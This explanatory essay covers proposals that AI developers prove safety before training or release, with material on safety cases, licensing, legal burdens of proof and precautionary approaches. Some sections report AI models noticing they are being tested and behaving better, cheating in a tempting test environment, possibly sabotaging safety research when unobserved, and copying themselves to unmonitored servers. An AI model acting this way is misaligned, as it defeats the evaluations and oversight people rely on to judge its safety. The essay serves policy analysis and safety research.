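# Requiring AI developers to prove safety, and whether regulators can check the proof

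## What it means to put the burden of proof on the developer

In law and regulation, the party with the burden of proof must supply convincing evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In debates about artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to a proposal that a company building an advanced AI system should have to show that the system is safe before training or releasing it, and that nobody else should have to show that it is dangerous. The proposal has supporters in two research communities that often disagree. AI safety researchers worry mainly about catastrophic harm from very capable systems, while AI ethics researchers worry mainly about harms such as discrimination and unaccountable corporate power. Critics reply that a regulator would still have to judge the company's evidence, and might be no better at this than anyone else.

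### One model under two rules

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, after giving outside testers access to early versions. One tester, the research organisation Apollo Research, looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that serves goals the developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, Apollo received one version on January 24 and another on January 26, and found nothing egregious. But the model often remarked that it was in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and stated that its testing provided no evidence "for or against" the model's alignment, and better experiments would have taken significant time.

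The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days checking whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally. It found no sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when testers asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it picked correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. The institute cautioned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. It had given much the same caution about its clean results for three earlier Anthropic models.

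Anthropic had a good deal of other evidence, from automated audits, pilot use and study of the model's internals, and judged that none of it stood in the way of release. But suppose a regulator had to decide on the two outside results alone. If critics had to prove danger, the regulator would allow the release, because neither tester has shown any. Given the same model and evidence, the regulator would delay the release if the developer had to prove safety. Apollo says its own work is not evidence of safety, and the institute's three days of testing covered a limited set of scenarios for one kind of sabotage.

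The choice of rule also affects who needs outsiders to have access to a model. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. Such a refusal leaves outsiders with little evidence if they have to prove danger, but a developer that has to prove safety loses test results that might have supported its own case.

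Clean test results are harder to interpret for newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes its quick experiment as very tentative. The experiment put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2, in which a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

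### Burden, standard and default

The term "burden of proof" comes from the courts, which have long had to decide cases on inconclusive evidence. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute over a disabled child's schooling, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005) distinguished two burdens that people confuse. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in a case. The burden of persuasion determines "which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced". Proposals for AI would put both on the developer, but the burden of persuasion is the one that changes outcomes.

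In that case, an administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden, and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for a change. Their best argument had been that the burden belongs with the side that knows the facts, and advocates now make the same argument about AI companies. O'Connor answered that the law already gave parents the school's records and an independent expert evaluation. She also observed that very few such cases end in a tie. Ties will be more common in AI testing, because a test that can reveal danger but cannot rule it out will leave many cases undecided.

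The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the evidence must be before the burden is met. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining people to mental hospitals, the U.S. Supreme Court described three levels. Ordinary civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, roughly "more likely than not". Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. For confinement, the Court chose the level between these two, "clear and convincing" evidence. It rejected the criminal standard because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, even for patients who badly needed care.

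A burden of proof on AI developers works as a ban if the standard is near-certainty and nobody knows how to reach it. If the standard is low enough, developers can meet it with the same inconclusive tests that prompted the demand for proof. A regulator that sets a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm it will accept, must still choose a standard of proof. For example, it might tolerate a one-in-100,000 chance of some disaster, but it would still have to say how sure it must be that the true chance is lower.

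The default rule determines whether a system goes ahead when nobody can show that it is safe or that it is dangerous. Usually the party with the burden of proof loses in that case, but a law can separate the default from the burden. For example, it could require a developer to file an argument for safety but still allow the release if the regulator has reached no view by a deadline. Some developers have also improvised their own default, which is to release a model with extra safeguards when they are uncertain about its dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous weapons-related abilities, although its tests had found no definitive evidence of them. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released ChatGPT Agent and a version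 of GPT-5.

### Affirmative safety, safety cases and licensing

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most explicit version of this proposal for AI. A regulator would name categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below the threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internals or how the developer trained it, and from facts about the company such as its information security and its capacity to respond to emergencies. The requirement is affirmative because it goes "beyond a mere absence of clear evidence of danger". The paper contrasts it with the risk management framework of the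 US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary and names no acceptable level of risk.

The usual vehicle for such a showing is a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A folder of test results does not qualify, and neither does a list of good practices followed, because a safety case has to explain why the evidence is enough. It also starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces. Simplified to three lines, their sketch for a publicly available model runs like this:

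- Claim: the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- Argument: the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, because it crosses none of the capability limits that experts have identified.
- Evidence: the experts' findings, the results of capability tests, a report by outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

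The middle line is an inability argument, which says the model is safe because of what it cannot do. The argument holds only within a stated scope. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software tools around the model, and must write a new safety case once progress exceeds that. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

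Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. An authority can grant licences based on a checklist instead of a safety case, and a company's board can use a safety case without involving a regulator. The demanding version of the proposal combines licensing with safety cases, so the developer may not proceed until an authority accepts its case.

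### Before training, internal use or release

Proposals often ask for proof before "development or deployment", although the available evidence differs greatly between the two. Before public release, the finished model exists and testers can examine it for as long as the schedule allows.

A company can use a model for its own coding and research well before releasing it, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover this stage. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this stage should worry regulators because a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, for instance by getting past the company's security and copying itself to a server that nobody monitors.

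Demanding proof before training would cover that danger and prevent the most harm, but this proof is also the hardest to supply, because there is no model to test yet and the developer has to predict what it will be able to do. The common approach is to watch existing models for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two may appear together, leaving no warning period. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that engineers traditionally list every hazard before a system operates, while AI developers discover new capabilities and risks only after testing under conditions like real use.

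### The verification problem

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a system is safe. That is difficult when people cannot fully follow or test what the system does, which is known as the verification problem. Part of the problem is that a model that completes a dangerous task is clearly capable of it, but a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt or better tools. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With new software built around it, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt, and all of them when allowed several.

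Testing depends on human judgment from the start, because someone has to choose the tests. Evaluators look for the dangers they can think of, but a model trained on far more material than any person has read may have abilities that nobody thought to check.

Someone then has to interpret the results, and in two of Anthropic's assessments this took judgment rather than a formula. One of the company's capability thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job, though some thought it might come close with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude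 Mythos 5.1, published that September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Finally, someone must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a completed documentation checklist cannot settle this. The assessor has to justify how much evidence to require, given how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed. At present, the assessor is largely the developer itself. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Affirmative safety would give those decisions to a public authority, whose staff would need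 to be able to make them well.

### How the question arose

The argument about human judgment began as a criticism of AI ethics. That field had developed audits, standard documentation for models, and impact assessments of who a system might harm. Safety researchers objected that each method depends on a person who can recognise a bad result, and would fail for systems much more capable than the people examining them. One way this could happen, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that systems get better at exploiting weak points in technical oversight and testing as they grow more capable, for instance by giving false but convincing answers.

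According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), regulators had begun by 2026 to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. Critics raised the same objection to these evaluations, questioning whether the results supported the conclusions people drew from them. The paper accepts the criticisms but denies that the tests are close to worthless. It proposes that each laboratory work out, before running a test, which claims the test could establish.

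Others argue that because the tests are weak, the burden of proof should move to developers. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, because current methods easily miss problems and governments may not quickly build the expertise to evaluate advanced systems reliably. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests: that they have considered every serious threat, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If a developer cannot justify these assumptions adequately, development should halt. Barnett and Thiergart add that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today.

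Both proposals still need people in government who can competently assess a developer's argument. Bengio and colleagues expect governments to set the thresholds and to employ experts and outside auditors who assess the safety cases. Under *Declare and Justify*, someone has to decide whether a justification is adequate. A government that cannot reliably test a model itself would have to judge whether an argument for the model's safety is sound.

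## The safety community's case for requiring proof first

In early 2023, one popular idea for catching dangerous language models was to have a specialist team test each one. Some people working on these tests assumed that a model was safe if the team found nothing wrong. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher who later led the work on affirmative safety, criticized that assumption in an April 2023 blog post, *Shifting the burden of proof*. He had heard people say that companies should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals, an independent testing group that later became METR, could find no fault, and he called this "pretty dangerous thinking". He wanted developers to supply evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it.

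### Unequal stakes and imperfect tests

Wasil argued for caution because one kind of mistake could be far worse than the other. Releasing a dangerous model could, at worst, destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Holding back a safe model would delay its benefits by a few years or decades.

Wasil also doubted that testers would see danger coming, because nobody knew when dangerous abilities would emerge, whether testers could detect them in time, or whether the science of testing would advance quickly enough. Many accounts of how AI could take over involve models with an incentive to hide what they can do, and in some the change comes suddenly. He granted that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but he did not want to rely on that.

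A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two reasons work together. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. Suppose also that the chance is 10% before testing, and that the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 2%, which is roughly twenty times too high. To justify release, the tests would have to catch about 99% of dangerous models. But someone who puts the initial chance at 0.01% would release the model without testing it. Much of the dispute about the burden of proof is therefore about how likely danger is before testing.

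Wasil's other main reason was that developers would probably produce the best tests, because they have more money, expertise and access to the newest models than any independent group. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* made a similar argument and lost, partly because they had other ways to get the facts, whereas outside testers of AI models mostly have only the access the company grants.

His model for the rule was the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes a drug company do the research, report the risks and wait for approval. He did not claim that Washington would probably build something similar for AI, and he did not think anyone could yet say what evidence would be enough. One possibility he mentioned was a full or nearly full explanation of how a model makes its decisions. Companies would have to develop the tests that could prove safety, and until they did, he wrote, "we should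 err on the side of caution".

### Moving the demand back to training

Wasil's post dealt with existing models, though he expected a complete regime to cover training as well. Six months later, he and Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote recommendations for the UK's AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed forbidding training above a certain size unless the developer first gives affirmative evidence of safety.

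They measured size by the computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, but a regulator can know it before the model exists. It also depends on large quantities of expensive hardware, which are hard to hide. The plan has two limits:

- Below a "danger threshold", developers carry on as before.
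- Above it, a company must convince a national or international regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low.
- Above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, no company may train a model at all. Only a new international institution could do so, once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do it safely.

As evidence of safety, Miotti and Wasil wanted, at a minimum, a compelling case that the system would not deceive people of its own accord. Their other examples were very demanding. A company might have to show that it knows every fact the model has learned, that it can keep the model from ever producing certain content, or that getting around the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. They offered these as illustrations and conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". They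 took that ignorance as a reason to hold back, while critics reply that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban.

*Taking control* also attacked the main alternative at the time, the responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company voluntarily tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them larger, and promises stronger safeguards if it finds any. Anthropic had just published one, and ARC Evals was promoting the idea. Miotti and Wasil charged that these policies reverse the usual burden of proof in high-risk industries, because development continues until testers have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous. They objected that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, and may abandon the policy if it considers a competitor more dangerous. They also pointed out that the approach needs a complete list of dangerous scenarios and a reliable test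 for each, and nobody has either.

The charge fairly describes what triggers the policies, but it fits their later stages less well. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company not to develop models in a higher risk class until its security could probably stop criminals from stealing them. That puts a burden on the developer, and Wasil and colleagues cited the commitment the following year as a precedent for the kind of security evidence they wanted. Anthropic moved further towards its critics' position when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it still judged its own evidence, which was their other complaint.

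### Licences, and what happens in doubtful cases

A more moderate proposal had appeared in July 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring a government licence to release a highly capable model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They gave practical reasons for the second licence. Thieves may steal a model before its release, and a company may use it internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

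They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate, and they warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. To get a release licence, a developer would have to show that it had met safety standards such as risk assessments and outside scrutiny. To get a development licence, it might have to show that it had secured its models against theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before starting a new training run. A regulator can check much of this without settling whether the model is dangerous.

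The proposal differs most from affirmative safety when the evidence is inconclusive. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads scientific papers, including biology papers, at a human level but cannot produce new insights. Assessors have found no severe risk but are uncertain, because later improvements might make the model more dangerous. Under the proposal, the developer could release the model but might have to keep its weights (the numbers that training produces) away from high-risk parties and monitor it carefully for a period such as 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared, the model could then count as posing none. The developer would have to withhold the model only if assessors found severe risks and were not confident enough that safeguards would contain them.

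Wasil's rule would keep the same assistant off the market. The case for Anderljung and colleagues' default is that many users will discover things about a model that a small team of testers will not. Relying on users in this way works well for harms that start small and that a company can stop by withdrawing the model, but poorly for the disasters Wasil had in mind, because the first clear evidence of danger might be the disaster itself.

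Licensing had some prominent supporters in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for AI, quotes Senate testimony by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who supported risk assessments before release as part of licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would license only developers with programmes for testing, risk management and incident reporting, and would let regulators audit them.

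### A burden that grows with the system

The proposal gained more scientific weight in May 2024, when *Science* published the article by Bengio and colleagues. Its 25 authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They rejected treating powerful new systems as "safe unless proven unsafe" and asked developers to make safety cases.

Besides the weakness of tests and of government expertise, the safety community had a political reason for requiring proof first. People disagree sharply about how far AI will advance, which makes it hard to agree on strict rules now. But a system is easier to show safe when it cannot do very much. Someone who expects progress to stall can therefore accept the rule because developers will find it easy to satisfy, while someone who expects rapid progress gets a rule that becomes stricter as the danger grows.

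Developers are finding it harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. By early 2026, for instance, Anthropic could no longer easily show that Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to do an entry-level researcher's job. A developer in that position needs another reason to think the model is safe, such as safeguards that work or evidence that the model has no harmful aims, and these are harder to establish than a lack of ability.

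Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to check safety themselves as well as place the burden of proof on developers. Regulators would have auditors on site from the start of a model's development, with access to its internals and permission to train it further to see what it could do. Governments would also run independent evaluations and hold developers liable for safety claims that turn out to be false. The threat of liability matters because a company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to overstate it.

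### Thresholds from the regulator, evidence from the developer

Wasil and colleagues worked out in 2024 what such a system might look like, with eight examples of risks and the highest probability that a regulator might accept for each:

| Highest acceptable probability | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks that threaten national security; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of human control over AI |
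| 1 in 10,000 | Large increases in discrimination, for example in hiring or policing; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power; an unexpected economic shock from automation |

Wasil and colleagues stress that both the categories and the numbers are illustrative. A regulator that adopted numbers like these would also need to specify a time period and whether each limit covers one model or one company, because the table includes neither. If companies released 50 models in a year and each carried a 1-in-100,000 risk of a biological disaster, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000. If the limit instead covered all of a company's activity for a year, and five companies each carried that same risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 20,000.

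The same kind of confusion has already arisen over the nuclear precedent. *Taking control* describes a US nuclear safety goal as a 0.1% limit on the chance that a reactor raises cancer risks for people living nearby, but a footnote in the 2024 paper explains that the goal is 0.1% of certain other risks the population already faces.

Once the regulator has set the thresholds, the developer has to gather evidence that its model stays below them. Behavioural evidence, which comes from what the model does, is more convincing when testers have tried many varied and realistic inputs, including deliberate attacks. Wasil and colleagues recommend an experiment called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between a novice's and an expert's. The novice helps to train the AI by rating its answers. The expert then checks whether it has learned to do the task correctly or only to give wrong answers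 that the novice believes. If it has learned to please the novice, the training method will probably not keep a more capable system honest with people who know less than it does.

Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model always follows instructions or does so only while it is being watched. Wasil and colleagues propose testing the developer's tools on this problem. Testers train perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive in this way, and choose inputs on which all of them give identical answers. The developer must then identify the deceptive models by examining their internals, repeatedly and in different settings. A simpler test is whether the developer can predict how a model will behave in situations it has not encountered.

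Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system. Wasil and colleagues describe mathematical guarantees that cover the training process, the code or the hardware, ensuring that any model the process produces has certain safety properties. They expect such methods to be more expensive than current ones. They write that if researchers found one that worked, governments might have to require it for the most capable models.

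The last type is operational evidence, which concerns the company itself. A developer could show that it protects its models from theft. It could let independent inspectors observe its staff at work, interview them and review how its managers have handled past safety decisions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. It could also show that it has an emergency plan that includes alerting national security officials and shutting a model down quickly.

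In 2024 a developer could realistically supply behavioural and operational evidence, but very little evidence from model internals or formal guarantees. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that formal guarantees for leading models were rare. Developers therefore lacked the kind of evidence that could expose a model that behaves well only when observed. This has improved somewhat, and by 2026 Anthropic was citing work on its models' internals when it decided on releases.

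Wasil and colleagues insist on such evidence because they think a good safety record is a poor substitute for understanding. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Earlier flights had returned safely with eroded seals. Feynman argued that the erosion showed the equipment was not working as its designers expected, so the earlier successes gave no assurance about the next flight.

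A related framework, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), sorts the arguments a developer could build from such evidence. It mentions a California bill that, as first drafted, called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. The governor vetoed a later version.

### Where supporters disagree

Supporters who want the rule to apply before training disagree widely on how large a training run should trigger it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found suggested limits of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest limit is 10,000 times the lowest. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that need extra scrutiny, so most of the proposals would also cover models trained with far less computation than those the Act treats as the riskiest.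 The limits would also have to change often, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

Another disagreement is about how far to rely on numbers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, support affirmative safety and want regulators to set the thresholds. But they warn that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters vary widely, and that a regulator who looks only at numbers will neglect dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. They would combine estimates with qualitative judgment and leave a margin for error. For example, a regulator might set the limit for a dangerous skill at halfway to human expert level. It might also ignore a model's safeguards when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold, because users can easily get around them.

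Raman and colleagues also noticed that if any detectable increase in a dangerous ability counted as intolerable, a developer would have an incentive not to look too closely. They would therefore treat a small increase as a reason for more testing and reserve prohibition for larger ones.

Proposals also differ on whether the developer should have to file a case at all. Bengio and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues want the developer to make an argument for the authority to assess, while the licence Anderljung and colleagues describe depends more on meeting set standards. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit a developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Auditors would do more of the work under this treaty, and the proposal does not settle what they should do if they cannot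 tell whether the risks are acceptable.

Some people in the field doubt that governments will shift the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti and Wasil with Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they act. He recommends tests whose results would be hard to dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. This approach accepts the burden of proof that Wasil objected to and tries to make it easier to meet.

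### From safety cases to a prohibition

In October 2025 a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, took the demand much further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry.

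Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell's view that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It does have the form of a burden of proof with a very high standard, but it works differently from a safety case. The statement does not name an authority that a company could apply to or an acceptable level of risk, and the evidence would have to persuade scientists generally. A developer that persuaded them would still need the public's consent, which safety evidence cannot guarantee. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

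Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted an agreement to put such a prohibition into effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is below the scale of some existing models, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use current systems.

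Scher and colleagues rejected licensing because regulators do not know how to make advanced AI share human values any more than companies do. They reason that a licensing authority cannot recognise a good answer to a problem that nobody has solved. They acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful technology and the US lead in AI, and would create some openings for authoritarian governments. It would also have to be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

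The US debate in 2026 has been about more modest rules. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that the federal government hold every major developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. In July it had complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. In June the Trump administration had restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI called a de facto licensing scheme. ARI also objected that the government had not specified its criteria, and without them a company cannot know what it has to prove.

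The leading companies now accept some duty to produce evidence. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's plan includes a compulsory government evaluation before release. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical reading of that plan, the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. On this reading, OpenAI would have to submit its models for testing but would not have to prove them safe before release.

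The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also proposed shifting the burden after harm has occurred, with a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute calls such proof an "impossible burden" for outsiders, because the evidence about how a company designed and trained its model stays inside the company. A court can apply this rule without deciding in advance whether a model is safe. But the rule helps only if victims survive to sue and the developer can pay, and it does not stop a company that underestimates the danger from going ahead.

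## Precautionary demands from the AI ethics side

In the 1990s, before the debate about catastrophic AI, environmental campaigners complained that outsiders could not prove what only companies knew about toxic substances. In 2017, six years before Wasil's blog post, a lawyer proposed requiring a US agency's approval before anyone could sell a dangerous algorithm. People who work on discrimination, surveillance and faulty automated decisions have since made several similar proposals. Like the safety community, they want developers to carry the burden of proof, but they mostly ask for proof about one particular use, such as hiring, and much of that proof consists of things people can count.

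### The precautionary principle

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, to discuss toxic substances and environmental damage. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the conveners, gives the statement they agreed on. Under the statement, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should carry the burden of proof.

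A government can restrict a chemical on incomplete evidence and gather the missing evidence itself, without requiring the manufacturer to prove the chemical safe. The best-known version of the precautionary principle in international law is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but the burden of proof does not shift to the manufacturer.

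The Wingspread group wanted the second part because they thought existing methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, gave new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product turned out to be harmful, its victims had the difficult job of proving what had hurt them. The group also wanted the people who might be affected to take part in the decision, and decision-makers to consider alternatives, including not going ahead.

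Another argument for moving the burden of proof is that the party causing a danger may hold most of the relevant information. Judge Weeramantry made this argument in a dissent in 1995, when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine French nuclear testing. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend it to AI developers. They think developers should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them, and that governments should refuse authorisation until then. They cite as precedent a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, which required countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that it would do no harm.

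Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues are writing about human extinction, so both the AI ethics camp and the camp concerned with extinction now use the principle.

Weeramantry's argument fits some kinds of AI better than others. An employer that screens applicants with software has records of everyone it rejected, while each rejected applicant sees only their own result. Moving the burden of proof to the employer or its supplier therefore puts it on someone who can meet it. The developer of a general model has better access than outsiders, but it can't know how the model will behave in every situation its users will create, so much of what a regulator would want to know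 is not yet known to anyone.

Druzin and colleagues also quote a well-known objection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that the precautionary principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Delaying a product can also harm people. For example, holding back a tool that detects cancer early exposes patients to the risk of a later diagnosis. Several AI proposals partly address this objection by requiring developers to prove that their products are useful as well as safe, so that the regulator can weigh the benefits against the risks.

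### Approval for a stated use

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017), a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. The agency would leave most software alone. For the most complex and dangerous algorithms, applicants would have to show that the product was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would be in place against misuse.

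He preferred approval in advance because he expected courts to struggle afterwards. Suppose a hiring algorithm passes over women. The cause might be a programmer's typing error, a flaw in the training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance. A rejected applicant could hardly find out which. If the company has to meet a performance standard first, nobody needs to trace the cause. Tutt gave some sample standards:

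- A self-driving car must, with 95% statistical confidence, have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and 80 injuries per 100 million miles, figures he based on US traffic in 2012.
- A program that screens job applicants must, with 95% confidence, not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours.

The agency could also approve an algorithm only for certain uses, such as cruise control on highways, and punish anyone who sold or used it for other purposes.

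Even a clear standard can require a lot of testing before release. If fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a car that never had one would still need to drive about 265 million miles before its developer could claim 95% confidence that it met Tutt's limit. Rarer harms require more testing, so this is a much bigger obstacle for anyone trying to rule out a disaster that might happen once than it is for car makers.

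Two law professors, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, went further than Tutt. In *From Transparency to Justification* (May 2022), they proposed that the law presume high-risk AI models unlawful until their developers justify them. "High-risk" is the European Union's term for AI in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they turned the proposal into a licensing scheme, under which a provider would have to show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

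Malgieri and Pasquale modelled their proposal on the EU's data protection law, which already makes organisations prove that they handle personal data lawfully. They admitted that such a standard might seem unworkable when so many companies already use AI. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people, and use licence fees to help pay for the regulators.

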